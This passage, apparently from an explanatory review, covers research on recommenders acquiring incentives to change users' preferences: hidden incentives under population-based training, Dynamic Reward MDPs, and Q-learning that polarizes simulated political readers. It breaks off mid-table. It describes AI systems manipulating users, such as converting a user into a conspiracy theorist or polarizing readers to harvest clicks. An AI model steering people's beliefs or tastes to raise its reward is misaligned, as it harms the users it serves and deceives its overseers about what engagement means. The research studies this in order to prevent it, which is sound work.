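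One explanation is that the outer loop accounts for rewards further into the future. Over an interval of T steps from the same starting point, constant cooperation earns T/2 − 1 more than constant defection, so it earns 1/2 less over one step but 4 more over ten. Krueger and colleagues tested this explanation by using a second copy of REINFORCE as the outer loop, rewarded for the total over the interval. This outer loop produced cooperation only when the interval was longer than one step, as the explanation predicts.

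But population-based training produced cooperation even with an interval of one step, when its horizon was no longer than that of the learners inside it. The other explanation is that a learner's present behaviour correlates with the situation it is in. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated a moment ago, so it starts from the better row of the table. The outer loop compares learners' rewards without accounting for where each learner started.

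The paper illustrates this with five learners that all cooperate. One switches to defecting and earns 1/2 while the others earn 0, so the outer loop replaces one of the cooperators with a copy of it. At the next step the copy earns 1/2, because it has taken over a position where the last move was cooperation. The original defector drops to −1/2, the lowest score in the group, so the outer loop replaces it with a copy of the newer one. A step later both defectors earn −1/2 and the three cooperators still earn 0, so selection now favours cooperation. In each position, defecting raises the score for one step and then lowers it for whichever learner is there.

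### How a myopic algorithm can learn to cooperate by itself

To isolate the effect of correlation, the researchers removed the outer loop and used Q-learning, which estimates the average reward of each action and usually picks the one with the higher estimate. They set γ to zero and made the learner act at random 10 percent of the time.

If its previous moves were evenly split between cooperating and defecting, the learner would estimate an average reward of 0 for defecting and −1/2 for cooperating, so it would defect. But it mostly repeats its previous move. In a long run of defections, nearly every defection follows another one, so defecting earns about −0.45 on average. Cooperating earns about −0.05 during a long run of cooperation.

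Some learners therefore got stuck in a cycle. The learner switched to defecting when its estimate for defecting was higher, but each further defection lowered that estimate. Once it fell below the estimate for cooperating, the learner switched back. In these runs both estimates stayed near −0.07 and the learner cooperated 80 to 90 percent of the time. In the runs that passed, the estimates settled at about −0.45 for defecting and −0.92 for cooperating, so the learner kept defecting.

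Three of the five runs shown in the main text failed, as did ten of the thirty in the larger set that includes them. According to the appendix, failures appeared only when the researchers gave each learner an artificial memory of having defected twice in a row with a reward of −1/2 and set its first "previous move" to cooperate. Without this kind of start, Q-learning always learned to defect. Once the cycle had begun it could last, since some runs were still cooperating after 50,000 steps, though the researchers did not prove that it would never end.

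The Q-learning result shows that setting γ to zero doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour, but it is only weak evidence that ordinary Q-learning systems will fail this way. The failures under population-based training are more worrying, because they needed no special starting conditions and became more common as the outer loop got stronger.

### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues also proposed a remedy, *context swapping*. They run as many copies of the environment as there are learners and move every learner to the next copy after each step. A learner that cooperates now still makes the next step easier, but for another learner. Because population-based training ranks learners against one another, helping another learner lowers a learner's chance of being copied. The method works best when there are more environments than steps between the outer loop's selections, so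 that no learner returns to an environment it has improved before the next selection.

Context swapping brought the results of both unit tests close to those for plain learners. The main exception was a population of ten with an interval of one step, where learners still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time. Context swapping also stopped every Q-learning run from settling into cooperation.

These tests evaluate learning algorithms, and it is not obvious how to apply them to a finished model. *Testing for consequence blindness in LLMs*, a proposal by one of the paper's authors, considers running the second test on language models. One obstacle is that someone must tell the model its goal, whereas in the original test the reward shapes the learner during training. Another is that the model might cooperate because it is imitating far-sighted people in its training text, in which case the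 result would reveal little about the incentives its training created.

### A simulated news site

The unit tests contain no users. To get closer to a real recommender, Krueger and colleagues simulated a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Each type of reader has a level of interest in each type of article and a level of loyalty, which determines how often those readers visit.

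At each step, one reader arrives, the recommender puts an article at the top of the page, and the reader clicks on something. The reader type's loyalty then changes in proportion to its interest in the top article, so well-served readers come back more often. Next, its interest in that type of article rises by 0.003, and the simulation rescales all its interests so that a gain for one topic lowers its interest in the others. The recommender is a small neural network that learns to predict clicks.

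The simulation therefore builds in both kinds of shift, and every recommender will cause some. The experiment tests whether an outer loop causes more. The researchers trained 20 recommenders in parallel, each with its own copy of the readers. They ran 20 trials with population-based training as the outer loop and 20 without it, matching the random starting conditions. Every ten steps, the outer loop selected for accuracy, copying the recommenders' networks but not their readers.

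With the outer loop, accuracy rose faster, readers' interests shifted sooner and further, and the mix of readers changed faster. In most runs, a single type of reader dominated the site within a few hundred steps.

More accurate recommenders might cause more drift simply by showing users what they already like, so the researchers also compared drift at equal levels of accuracy. The recommenders with the outer loop caused less drift than the others below 60 percent accuracy and more above it. Krueger and colleagues conclude that only fairly strong learners can pick up on the incentive that the outer loop reveals.

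That comparison matches recommenders on accuracy but not on how long they had been running. Since those with the outer loop became accurate sooner, some of their extra drift above 60 percent accuracy may just reflect more time spent at that level. The results also depend on the settings, and the pattern held as long as readers started out evenly mixed and their loyalty changed faster than their interests.

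Context swapping didn't work on the news site. Combined with population-based training, it had no clear effect on drift, and without population-based training it mainly slowed learning. This is probably because the copies of the site become different from one another. After a few hundred steps, one copy's audience might want sport and another's politics, so a recommender that has adapted to one performs badly on the other. In the prisoner's dilemma, every copy keeps the same rules, so a learner can move between copies without relearning anything.

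### What later work found

These results are several years old and come from very small models. Krueger, Maharaj and colleagues presented a first version, *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*, at a machine learning safety workshop in 2019, and the full paper appeared in 2020. The news recommender has one hidden layer of 100 units, and the policy in the second unit test is a single number. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, has published code that replicates parts of the second test.

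The most informative follow-up on the news site comes from Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They reran the simulation 100 times with modest changes, such as ten recommendations per step, and kept population-based training in place. In some versions, they changed how the outer loop scored the recommenders. Instead of crediting a recommender with the clicks it got from readers as they now were, they estimated the clicks it would have got if its recommendations had not altered readers' interests. A recommender could no longer improve its score by changing tastes. (Later work on removing such incentives builds on this idea of a path-specific objective.)

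Readers' interests then drifted less, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. The researchers had changed only the score used for selection, so this result is better evidence than the original comparison was that the outer loop had been rewarding recommenders for shifting readers' interests. It supports the central claim of the 2020 paper, at least in this simulation.

But removing the incentive did not stop the drift. Even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some, because the simulated readers became more interested in whatever they saw. Accurate recommenders caused more, because they showed the same topics more often. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that removing an incentive makes a system safe only if the thing it might influence is *stable*, meaning that unintended side effects are unlikely to do harm. The simulated readers do not meet this condition.

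They also tried context swapping and found that it slowed drift at first but increased it later. Moving constantly between environments slowed the recommenders' early learning, but it also kept them from overfitting to one audience, so they eventually became more accurate and caused more drift. Farquhar and colleagues point to two flaws in the method. Learners return to the same environment after a full rotation, so swapping weakens the incentive without removing it, and the environments diverge in the meantime.

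### Feedback loops that need no incentive

If random recommendations can shift people's interests, such a shift among a platform's users is not evidence that its recommender has learned to cause it. Two other groups of researchers modelled feedback loops without assuming that the system acts on an incentive to change its users.

*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) rules out changes in taste by holding every user's preferences fixed in simulated communities of 100 people. The users choose items partly by how much they expect to like them and partly by how high the recommender ranks them. A recommender trained on those choices therefore learns partly from its own earlier rankings.

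The researchers compared recommenders that trained once with recommenders that retrained at every step on all the data so far. To measure how alike people's behaviour had become, they paired each user with the one the recommender treated as most similar, then divided the number of items both had chosen by the number either had chosen. If Mina and her neighbour have each picked ten videos and share five, the result is 5/15, or one third. The researchers used a recommender that knew everyone's true preferences as the baseline, because it would also lead similar people to choose some of the same items.

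After a single round of training, users' behaviour became slightly more alike and then returned to the baseline. With repeated retraining, all the recommenders except the random one made people's choices more alike than the ideal recommender did. The effect grew with each cycle, but people didn't benefit correspondingly more from their choices. Users who benefited less from the recommendations generally made choices closer to those of their nearest match. *T-RECS* (2021), a toolkit for simulating the social effects of recommenders, includes a new implementation of this model with both single and repeated training.

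Behaviour on such a platform converges without any change in users' preferences, so an engineer looking at the logs might wrongly conclude that tastes have narrowed. This is still auto-induced distributional shift, because the recommender's behaviour alters the data it later trains on, even though the recommender does not search for ways to alter that data.

In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) allowed users' interests to change. In their simulation, a recommender shows a user five of 100 items at a time. A click moves her interest in an item by a small step, and seeing it without clicking moves her interest by the same step in the other direction. The size of the step differs between items. The researchers call her interests *degenerate* if they can move arbitrarily far from where they started, and they prove that this happens under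 mild conditions when she keeps seeing the same item indefinitely.

They then measured how fast interests moved under five recommenders over 5,000 steps. Interests moved slowest under the one that chose items at random, followed by two standard learning methods that balance trying new items against showing proven ones. Interests moved faster under an "oracle" that knew the user's current interests and showed her the items she liked most. They moved fastest by far under an "optimal oracle", which ignored current interests and chose items by how strongly a click on each would reinforce the user's interest in it. By design, this recommender also got the most clicks in the long run.

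In this model, the ordinary oracle is myopic, so rewards for future clicks play no part in its choices. It still shifts users' interests quickly because it is accurate. The optimal oracle fully pursues the incentive to gain future clicks, and the difference between the two is the extra drift that comes from choosing items for their effect on the user.

Like the news site example, this model is built on the assumption that exposure reinforces interest. It can show what would follow from that assumption, but not whether the assumption is true of people. Jiang and colleagues note that researchers can't observe interests directly and would need a good proxy to study the effect in practice.

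### Whether A/B testing acts like population-based training

If population-based training can turn myopic learners into ones that shift their users, the outer loop of repeated A/B testing may do the same to a myopic ranker. The analogy is reasonable, but whether it holds depends on how the company runs its tests.

Both procedures score a version by results that include its own earlier effects on the same people. If a ranker has narrowed Mina's tastes during the first two weeks of a test, the extra taps this produces in the third week count in its favour.

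Test length also affects which ranker wins. For example, a hypothetical ranker might lose 1 percent of watch time for the first three weeks, while users' tastes are shifting, and gain 2 percent from then on. It would lose a one-week test and win a twelve-week one. But even a one-week test could select for changes in users that raise watch time within days.

Population-based training revealed the incentive even over a single step, so a short interval alone is no protection. This happened because each learner began the step in a situation that its own earlier behaviour had probably created. A new A/B test removes this advantage because random assignment gives both versions users with similar histories. The advantage could return if the company kept the same people on the same version for a long time and then compared the groups over a short period.

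Keeping user groups separate matters for a similar reason. During a test, Mina stays with one version, and any change in her affects that version's score. When the test ends, she returns to the general pool and may be assigned to any version in the next one. If the first version changed her tastes in March, she is more predictable for all its competitors in June. This reshuffling resembles context swapping, but it happens between tests rather than at every step. It weakens selection for changes that raise scores only after a test has ended, but not for changes that raise scores during the test.

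Companies also tend to exert much less selection pressure. The researchers trained populations of up to 1,000 learners and selected among them every few steps, whereas NetEase's engineers documented nine launch reviews over several months. Population-based training also copies a network's learned parameters, which Krueger and colleagues say gives it more control than most outer loops have. Companies often use A/B tests to choose between model designs or reward definitions, which affect the trained network less directly. When companies tune the weights in a ranking formula by automated search, the process is closer to the researchers' experiment.

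Finally, people decide which rankers to test and launch, whereas population-based training varies its learners at random and copies the winners automatically. Reviewers could reject a winning ranker that narrows users' tastes if they measure the narrowing, but such a ranker would look good on both time spent and retention. Human choice can also speed up the search. An engineer who notices that serials bring users back can propose a ranker that favours them, without waiting for one to arise at random.

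A company could measure the effect by extending an ordinary test in which two groups of users get different versions of a recommender. After several months, it would move both groups to the same recommender and compare what they choose. If the two groups had similar tastes at the start and still choose differently some weeks after the switch, the versions have probably changed what people want, or at least their habits. If the difference disappears as soon as the recommendations are the same, it probably came from what each version showed them.

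## How the planning horizon changes the incentive to influence users

The length of an A/B test and the horizon used in training both affect whether a recommender can be rewarded for changing its users. Researchers have disagreed about which horizons are risky. Krueger and colleagues favoured myopic learners, which have no incentive to give up immediate reward to make users more predictable later. Engineers at YouTube tried longer horizons, partly to stop their recommender from favouring clickbait. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows how both positions can be right, using a mathematical model of a user whose preferences respond to what the system does.

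### A user whose judgement can change

Reinforcement learning theory usually describes a task as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T that gives the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward function R. The reward function never changes, so the same action with the same result always earns the same reward. This works for chess, where checkmate has a fixed value, but less well for Mina, who might skip a video about a celebrity quarrel in January and watch it to the end in June, after six months of similar videos.

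Carroll and colleagues extend the MDP to a *Dynamic Reward MDP*, written ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩. Each θ in Θ is a cognitive state of the user, meaning anything that affects how she evaluates events, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, R_θ. The transition function gives the probability of the next cognitive state as well as the next state of the world, so an action can change how the user will judge later actions.

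This raises a question that an ordinary MDP doesn't have. If Mina judges the same video differently in January and June, whose judgement should count? Training on cumulative engagement answers this by default. Her taps in June come from Mina as she is in June, and the training total simply adds them to the taps she made in January. If R(a; θ) is the reward for action a as judged by a user in cognitive state θ, the system maximizes

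R(a₀; θ₀) + R(a₁; θ₁) + R(a₂; θ₂) + …

up to its horizon H. Carroll and colleagues call this the *real-time reward* objective. A recommender can increase the total by choosing actions that suit the current θ, or by choosing actions that lead to a θ that is easier to please. Nothing in the sum distinguishes the two.

Treating θ as part of the state of the world would make the reward function fixed again, but someone would still have to decide which cognitive state to use when evaluating each action. The obvious choice is the user's current one, which gives the real-time objective again.

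### Turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist

In the paper's main example, a system can either show a user named Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob is a conspiracy theorist at the next step if the system shows them, and returns to his original self if it does nothing. Bob scores the actions as follows.

| | Show conspiracies | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Bob originally** | −100 | +10 |
| **Bob as a conspiracy theorist** | +100 | −100 |

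Bob originally wants the system never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he later comes to believe them. Once he believes them, he wants to see them all the time. No policy is best by both standards, a situation that Carroll and colleagues call normative ambiguity.

Suppose the system maximizes real-time reward. The first conspiracy theory gives a reward of −100, because Bob still dislikes conspiracy theories when he sees it. Every later one gives 100.

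| Horizon | Always show conspiracies | Always do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | −100 | 10 |
| 2 steps | 0 | 20 |
| 3 steps | 100 | 30 |
| 10 steps | 800 | 100 |

Over H steps, showing Bob conspiracies earns 100(H − 2) and doing nothing earns 10H. The system therefore leaves him alone when the horizon is one or two steps and converts him when it is longer. Only the horizon differs between rows, since the users and their scores stay the same.

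One could defend the objective by arguing that perhaps the system should convert Bob, since, if the scores are right, he is unhappy for one step and happy from then on. Carroll and colleagues reply that adding the scores assumes that a point from the original Bob is worth the same as a point from the converted one, which philosophers dispute. Letting the original Bob object more strongly when the horizon is longer doesn't help either. If he can lower his score to −1,000 to prevent the change, the converted Bob can raise his own score to protect it, and neither has a reason to stop.

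The objective looks worse in a second example, where the user prefers to be left alone whether or not she has been influenced. She originally scores being left alone 5 and being influenced 0. Once influenced, she scores them 25 and 20. Over ten steps, leaving her alone earns 50, while influencing her for nine steps and stopping on the tenth earns 0 + 8 × 20 + 25 = 185. The system therefore influences her against her preference in both states, because she gives everything higher scores once influenced. A recommender trained on taps would have the same incentive to change users so that they tap more on whatever they see.

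Influence isn't always bad. Carroll and colleagues use the same numbers in an example about Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch. An AI personal trainer must decide whether to nudge her to exercise. She dislikes the nudges when she is tired but wants them once she has more energy. Many people who object to converting Bob would approve of nudging Diana, even though the two problems are mathematically identical. We can use the scores to identify an incentive to change someone, but to judge the change we need information about the person that the scores don't include. The paper compares real-time reward with seven other objectives and finds a weakness in every one.

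### When a change in the user is bound to pay

Whether a system has influenced someone depends on what would have happened otherwise. Carroll and colleagues use a policy of inaction as the baseline, and they call the way a user's cognitive state changes under that policy her *natural reward evolution*. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that maximizes it makes her cognitive state evolve differently. Inaction is hard to define for a news feed, because a feed has to show something. In their clickbait example, they treat showing ordinary news as inaction and acknowledge that this choice is somewhat arbitrary.

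Their definition is broader than the one used with causal diagrams because it includes side effects. If the best policy for an objective changes users, the objective has an influence incentive, even if changing them does not raise the score.

Theorem 1 gives a condition under which real-time reward always creates such an incentive at long horizons. It applies to a simple class of Dynamic Reward MDPs:

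- There are finitely many states and actions, and each action has a certain outcome.
- The user has two possible cognitive states, an original one θ₀ and a changed one θ₁.
- She moves to θ₁ only if the system takes a particular influence action in a state that it can reach.
- Once she has changed, she never changes back.

Let r̄(π, s, θ) be the long-run average reward per step of policy π, starting from state s and cognitive state θ. Let s₀ be the initial state and s′ the state just after the influence action. The theorem's condition is that some policy π satisfies

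r̄(π, s′, θ₁) − max r̄(π₀, s₀, θ₀) > ε

for some positive ε, where the maximum is over all policies π₀ that never influence the user. If this holds, then for a sufficiently long horizon, every policy that maximizes real-time reward influences her.

If the system could get more reward per step in the long run from the changed user than it could ever get from the original one, then changing her is optimal when the horizon is long enough. The proof compares the reward lost once in changing her, C, with the reward gained at each later step, g. Over a horizon of H steps, changing her increases total reward when (H − 1)g is greater than C.

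The theorem doesn't cover Bob's case, because he can change back, but the same arithmetic explains the result. Compared with doing nothing, the system loses 110 in the first step and gains 90 in each later one, so two later steps more than make up the loss. If the gain were only 1 per step, the system would need a horizon of 112 steps to come out ahead. An advantage too small to notice in a week of data could therefore make influence optimal over several months.

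The theorem assumes that rewards count in full however late they arrive. With a discount factor γ below 1, the later gains add up to at most gγ/(1 − γ), and influencing the user increases the total discounted reward only if this is greater than C. For Bob, this requires a γ above 0.55. At 0.95, the value Kuaishou used between sessions, the later gains are worth at most 19 times the gain from one step, so influence that causes a larger one-time loss would not increase the total, however long the user stayed.

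Whether the condition holds for a real platform depends on its users. If no change in Mina would increase her long-run engagement, the theorem doesn't apply to her. The theorem also describes the best possible policy, which a learning algorithm may never find.

### Clickbait pays only over a short horizon

A short horizon protects the user in the Bob example but harms the user in the clickbait example from Carroll and colleagues. In the latter, a misleading headline gets more engagement than a news story while the user trusts the app, but it leaves her disillusioned, and she engages less from then on.

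Suppose that while Mina trusts the app, she uses it for 8 minutes a day if it shows her clickbait and 5 if it shows her news. After one day of clickbait, she permanently loses that trust and uses the app for only 1 minute a day if it shows her clickbait and 3 if it shows her news. The table uses these invented numbers to compare her total minutes under three policies.

| Horizon | Clickbait on day one, then news | News every day | News, then clickbait on the last day |
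|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| 2 days | 11 | 10 | 13 |
| 3 days | 14 | 15 | 18 |
| 7 days | 26 | 35 | 38 |

A myopic recommender shows clickbait on day one because Mina would spend 8 minutes on it and only 5 on news. It then switches to news, which Mina prefers once she is disillusioned. Its total for the week is 26 minutes, whereas showing news every day would have produced 35. The myopic choice is bad for both Mina and the platform, but the reward that the recommender learns from doesn't include this loss.

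As the last column shows, if training treats each week as a separate task, the best policy ends every week with clickbait, because the loss of trust takes effect after that week's minutes are counted. But a recommender that looks two days ahead every day never reaches a last day. Each morning, news today and clickbait tomorrow would yield 13 minutes, while the reverse order would yield 11, so it chooses news every day. Two systems with "a horizon of two days" can therefore treat Mina differently, depending on whether training divides time into separate tasks or the system looks two days ahead every day.

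A longer horizon helps here because the harm eventually reduces engagement. If clickbait left Mina misinformed but just as willing to tap, no horizon, however long, would make the recommender avoid it.

### What a longer horizon changes

A longer horizon strengthens the incentive to influence users in the conspiracy example and weakens it in the clickbait example because it has several effects. It makes more kinds of influence possible, since a system whose training covers only three steps can't learn a plan that takes ten. It also gives the system time to make up for early losses from changing someone, as happened with Bob at the third step. And it includes later losses in the total, which made clickbait unattractive.

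As the horizon grows, the same kind of influence can go from not worthwhile to worthwhile and back again. In a numerical example from the appendix of Carroll and colleagues, doing nothing gives a reward of 1 per step. Influencing the user gives a reward of −10 in each of the first two steps, and she changes only after the second. Her changed state then gives 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by 1 at each step and eventually becoming negative.

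| Horizon | Total with influence | Total without | What the best policy does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | −10 | 1 | Influence is not yet possible |
| 5 steps | 4 | 5 | Leaves the user alone |
| 6 steps | 10 | 6 | Influences the user |
| 15 steps | 19 | 15 | Influences the user |
| 16 steps | 15 | 16 | Leaves the user alone |

Lengthening the horizon from 5 to 10 would create the incentive to influence users, and lengthening it from 10 to 20 would remove it. The researchers also construct an artificial case in which influence is optimal at every odd horizon and no even one, though they don't expect to see this in practice.

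A real feed can influence users in many ways, each with its own thresholds. Carroll and colleagues describe a hypothetical platform that could mislead people with clickbait or encourage addictive habits. Clickbait works immediately, while a habit takes time to form. If engineers lengthen the horizon enough to remove the incentive for clickbait, they may create an incentive to form habits. If they shorten it again to prevent the habits, the incentive for clickbait returns. There may be no horizon that avoids both.

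### How much protection myopia gives

Keeping a recommender myopic still removes any reward for influence that takes several steps to carry out or that loses engagement at first. A myopic system would never convert Bob, because the first conspiracy theory scores −100. But if he were already a conspiracy theorist, it would keep showing him conspiracy theories, because he would reward them. A myopic recommender can also narrow people's interests just by predicting them accurately, as in the simulation by Jiang and colleagues.

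Myopia is also common in the industry, according to *Impatient Bandits* (2025). But companies have a commercial reason to move away from it, since a myopic recommender can lose a lot of long-term engagement.

*Churn-Aware Recommendation Planning under Aggregated Preference Feedback* (2025) gives an example in which users keep returning until they get a recommendation they dislike. Half the users like items in category 1 with probability 0.95, and the other half with probability 0.1. Both halves like category 2 about equally (0.79 and 0.81). The app starts with no information about which half a new user belongs to. A myopic recommender always picks category 2, because a new user has an average 0.8 chance of liking it, compared with 0.525 for category 1.

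If a user likes each item with probability p and leaves at the first one she dislikes, the expected number she likes is p/(1 − p). Category 2 therefore gives about 4.0 liked items per user. Category 1 gives 19 for the first half of users and 0.11 for the second, an average of 9.55. The best long-term policy recommends category 1 to everyone. The paper also proves that the best policy can outperform the myopic one by an arbitrarily large factor.

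The best policy in this example more than doubles engagement by driving away nine in ten users in the second group with its first recommendation. This changes the audience without changing anyone's preferences, just as when users with varied tastes leave an app and its predictions become more accurate. The myopic recommender gets less engagement and serves both halves of the original audience about equally well.

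Recent work suggests that longer horizons also increase long-term value in practice, though some of the evidence is indirect. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) compares a recommender trained on the discounted reward from a whole session with ones trained to predict single actions. The session-level recommender was slightly worse at the standard test of retrieving the items people chose, but had the highest estimated long-term value. That estimate came from logged data and a model of user feedback, so errors in the model could affect the comparison.

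*Impatient Bandits* describes a Spotify project that optimized parts of the company's recommender for listening over months. Its developers assumed that recommendations improve long-term satisfaction largely by helping people form recurring habits with particular items, so the expected benefit of the longer horizon came largely from changing what users do. To an existing model that predicts brief engagement, they added a "stickiness" model, which forecasts how strong a listener's future habit with an item will be. The resulting recommender favours items partly for the habits they are likely to create, whereas one that predicted only the next tap would not. Such a habit may be just what the listener wants, as when someone keeps returning to a favourite podcast.

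It can also be hard to tell whether a recommender is myopic. Retraining a system that predicts later engagement, as Pinterest's does, amounts to a step of reinforcement learning. Carroll and colleagues argue that if engineers keep retraining the predictor on logs from the latest version, and its predictions are accurate enough, the recommender converges on the policy that reinforcement learning would find. They conclude that such a system's effective horizon may be as long as the longest horizon in its metrics.

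Bob's scores show how this could happen. Suppose a recommender picks the action with the higher predicted total over the current step and the next two. At first it does nothing for nearly everyone, but its logs contain a few exceptions, including some people who are already conspiracy theorists. The predictor learns the totals below.

| User and action | After the first training | After the second training |
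|---|---|---|
| Original Bob, do nothing | 30 | 30 |
| Original Bob, show conspiracies | −190 | 100 |
| Conspiracy theorist, do nothing | −80 | −80 |
| Conspiracy theorist, show conspiracies | 10 | 300 |

After the first training, converting someone has a very low predicted total, because the old recommender would have shown a new believer nothing he wanted. The recommender therefore shows conspiracies only to people who already believe them, which makes believers much more rewarding in the next set of logs. After the second training, showing conspiracies to the original Bob has a predicted total of 100, compared with 30 for doing nothing, so the recommender begins to convert people, even though the engineers have only retrained a predictor and never used reinforcement learning.

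On real platforms, long-term predictions are often inaccurate, users and content change between training runs, and filters and later ranking stages alter what people see. Carroll and colleagues note that nobody has studied how much these factors weaken the effect.

### User tampering in a simulated political feed

Carroll's examples are small enough to solve by hand, so they don't show whether a learning algorithm would discover such a strategy from clicks alone. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) tested this with simulated users in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*. They define *user tampering* as a recommender manipulating someone's opinions through its suggestions as part of a policy for maximizing long-term engagement.

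The analysis starts from a causal diagram, with arrows from each recommendation to the record of clicks and from the clicks to the reward. The diagram also needs a variable for the user's interests, which the system can't observe. Suppose two students have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics, one because she follows politics and the other because his friends are in the photos. The recommender has identical records for both, but only the first is likely to click on an article about national politics.

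Adding that variable gives the system a second route to reward, which is changing the user's interests. Kasirzadeh and Evans call tampering *learnable* if the system can raise its expected reward this way. A recommender *exploits* tampering if, in some situation, it makes a different recommendation from the one the same training would have produced if recommendations did not affect interests. The two terms roughly distinguish an incentive that is present from one that a learner pursues.

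The researchers distinguish this from *reward tampering*, in which a system interferes with the rule that calculates its reward. In a feed, the rule (for example, one point per click) stays as the designers wrote it. The recommender changes the person who clicks, who is part of the environment, not the reward function. Most proposed remedies for reward tampering don't work here because they assume that whatever the system might tamper with doesn't affect what the system observes next, whereas a user's interests affect every click.

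In the simulation, a recommender offers one user 30 political articles in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns one point per click. The "strong left" user starts with a 0.4 chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 0.1 chance for each of the other two kinds. The "moderate left" user starts with chances of 0.3, 0.25 and 0.1 for left, centre and right, and the centrist starts with 0.2, 0.4 and 0.2. Two right-wing users mirror the left-wing ones.

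The simulation also includes a polarization effect. Whenever the recommender shows a left-wing user a right-wing article, the simulation multiplies her chance of clicking on left-wing articles by a random factor that averages more than 1, capping the chance at 0.75. The same happens in reverse for right-wing users. Centrists don't change. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this on research by the sociologist Christopher Bail and colleagues, who found that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarization.

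The paper doesn't give the size of the factor, but a value of 1.1 shows why tampering might increase clicks. Showing the strong left user one right-wing article loses 0.3 expected clicks and raises her later chance of clicking on left-wing articles from 0.40 to 0.44. The recommender makes up the loss after eight more articles, so tampering increases expected clicks if the horizon is nine or more articles. Over 30 articles, showing her only left-wing ones gets 12 clicks on average. Showing her seven right-wing articles first would raise her chance of clicking on left-wing ones to the limit of 0.75 and get about 18 clicks.

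The researchers used Q-learning with a discount factor of 0.999, so rewards many steps ahead counted almost as much as immediate ones. The recommender's only input was a tally of how many articles it had shown from each source and how many the user had clicked. The researchers chose basic Q-learning over deep Q-learning, which is more common in industry, because the basic version provably converges on the best policy. With deep Q-learning, the recommender might have appeared harmless only because the algorithm had missed a higher-reward strategy.

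Across 10,000 test runs for each user, the recommender followed a similar pattern with all the left-wing and right-wing users. With left-wing users, it spent most of the first quarter of the run showing left-wing and centrist articles, which revealed the users' leanings. In the second quarter it mainly showed right-wing articles, which they were unlikely to click. In the second half it mainly showed left-wing articles, which the users had become more likely to click. With right-wing users it did the reverse. The pattern also appeared with four new users whose click probabilities had not occurred in training.

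Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition of exploitation refers to a comparison recommender whose suggestions have no effect on interests, but they don't report training one. The centrist user is a close substitute for that comparison, because the recommender had no way to polarize him in the simulation. It mostly showed him what he already liked, so the second phase with the other users probably served to polarize them, and not just to learn more about them.

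The polarizing strategy performed only slightly better than a crude alternative that recommended at random for ten articles and then kept to whichever source had the most clicks per article. The researchers find this worrying because training repeatedly arrived at the polarizing strategy, although a less manipulative one did almost as well. But the alternative also benefits from polarization by accident, since about three of its ten random articles would come from the opposing side. The comparison therefore can't show how much a recommender would lose by avoiding polarization altogether.

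The algorithm also had an easier task than it would have on a real platform. Each opposing article had an immediate effect that lasted for the rest of the run, nothing outside the feed changed anyone's opinions, and the researchers could simulate as many users as they needed. On a real platform, a small change in one person's politics would be hard to separate from the effects of the news, her friends and the time of year. The researchers acknowledge that their simulation is highly simplified and recommend trying more sources, longer runs and more realistic users.

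The main limitation is that the simulated users become more partisan because the researchers programmed them to. Bob becomes a conspiracy theorist for the same reason, and Carroll's 2022 simulation of preference shifts also assumes that users' tastes respond to what they see. Simulations like these show what an optimizer would do if people responded this way, but they aren't evidence that people do. If opposing articles had no effect on real readers, or made them more moderate, the same Q-learning algorithm trained on their clicks would have no incentive to learn the second phase.

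## Evidence on whether deployed feeds change people

Real readers react to opposing views less consistently than the simulated ones in Kasirzadeh and Evans's experiment. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues note in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024) that large field experiments meant to reduce polarization, for example by showing people more content from the opposing party, have found both decreases and increases in it.

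### Russell's claim and the request for evidence

In his book *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell argues that a feed designed to maximize clicks will find items people like to click on and also "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable." He adds that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, and that the algorithm learns to alter the user's mind to increase its own reward.

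zdgroff (2021), in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, quoted this passage on the Effective Altruism Forum, an online discussion site, and asked whether anyone could support it. zdgroff accepted that a sophisticated enough system would behave this way but doubted that existing ones did. It is hard to make a person more predictable, so any gain in accuracy might disappear in the noise, or be tiny compared with the gain from showing people what they already like. The post also distinguishes changing a preference from supplying information. Someone who discovers a new YouTube channel may click on its next few videos, which makes her easier to predict, but she may want the same things as before.

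Russell's argument combines three claims:

- Feeds change what their users think or want.
- The change raises engagement.
- The recommender causes the change because its training rewarded it for doing so.

Researchers can test whether feeds change people by randomly assigning them different feeds and then measuring something outside the feed, such as survey answers. Testing whether the change raises engagement is harder, because better recommendations also raise engagement. If Mina's app finds more videos of the kind she has always liked, she will watch more without having changed. Testing whether the training reward causes the change requires comparing recommenders trained on different rewards, because even a myopic recommender can shift users' interests in simulation just by being accurate.

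### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The strongest evidence that a commercial feed changes opinions comes from *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), which reports an experiment run in the summer of 2023 without X's cooperation. X let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one, which showed only posts from accounts they followed, newest first. The survey company YouGov recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who completed the final survey, about 85 percent said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

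Some participants were already using the chronological feed and the rest the algorithmic one, so the study contains two experiments. It measures the effect of switching the algorithm on for the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed, and of switching it off for the other 3,759. The table gives these effects in standard deviations, compared with people who stayed on their original feed. Affective polarization means hostility toward the opposing party.

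| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
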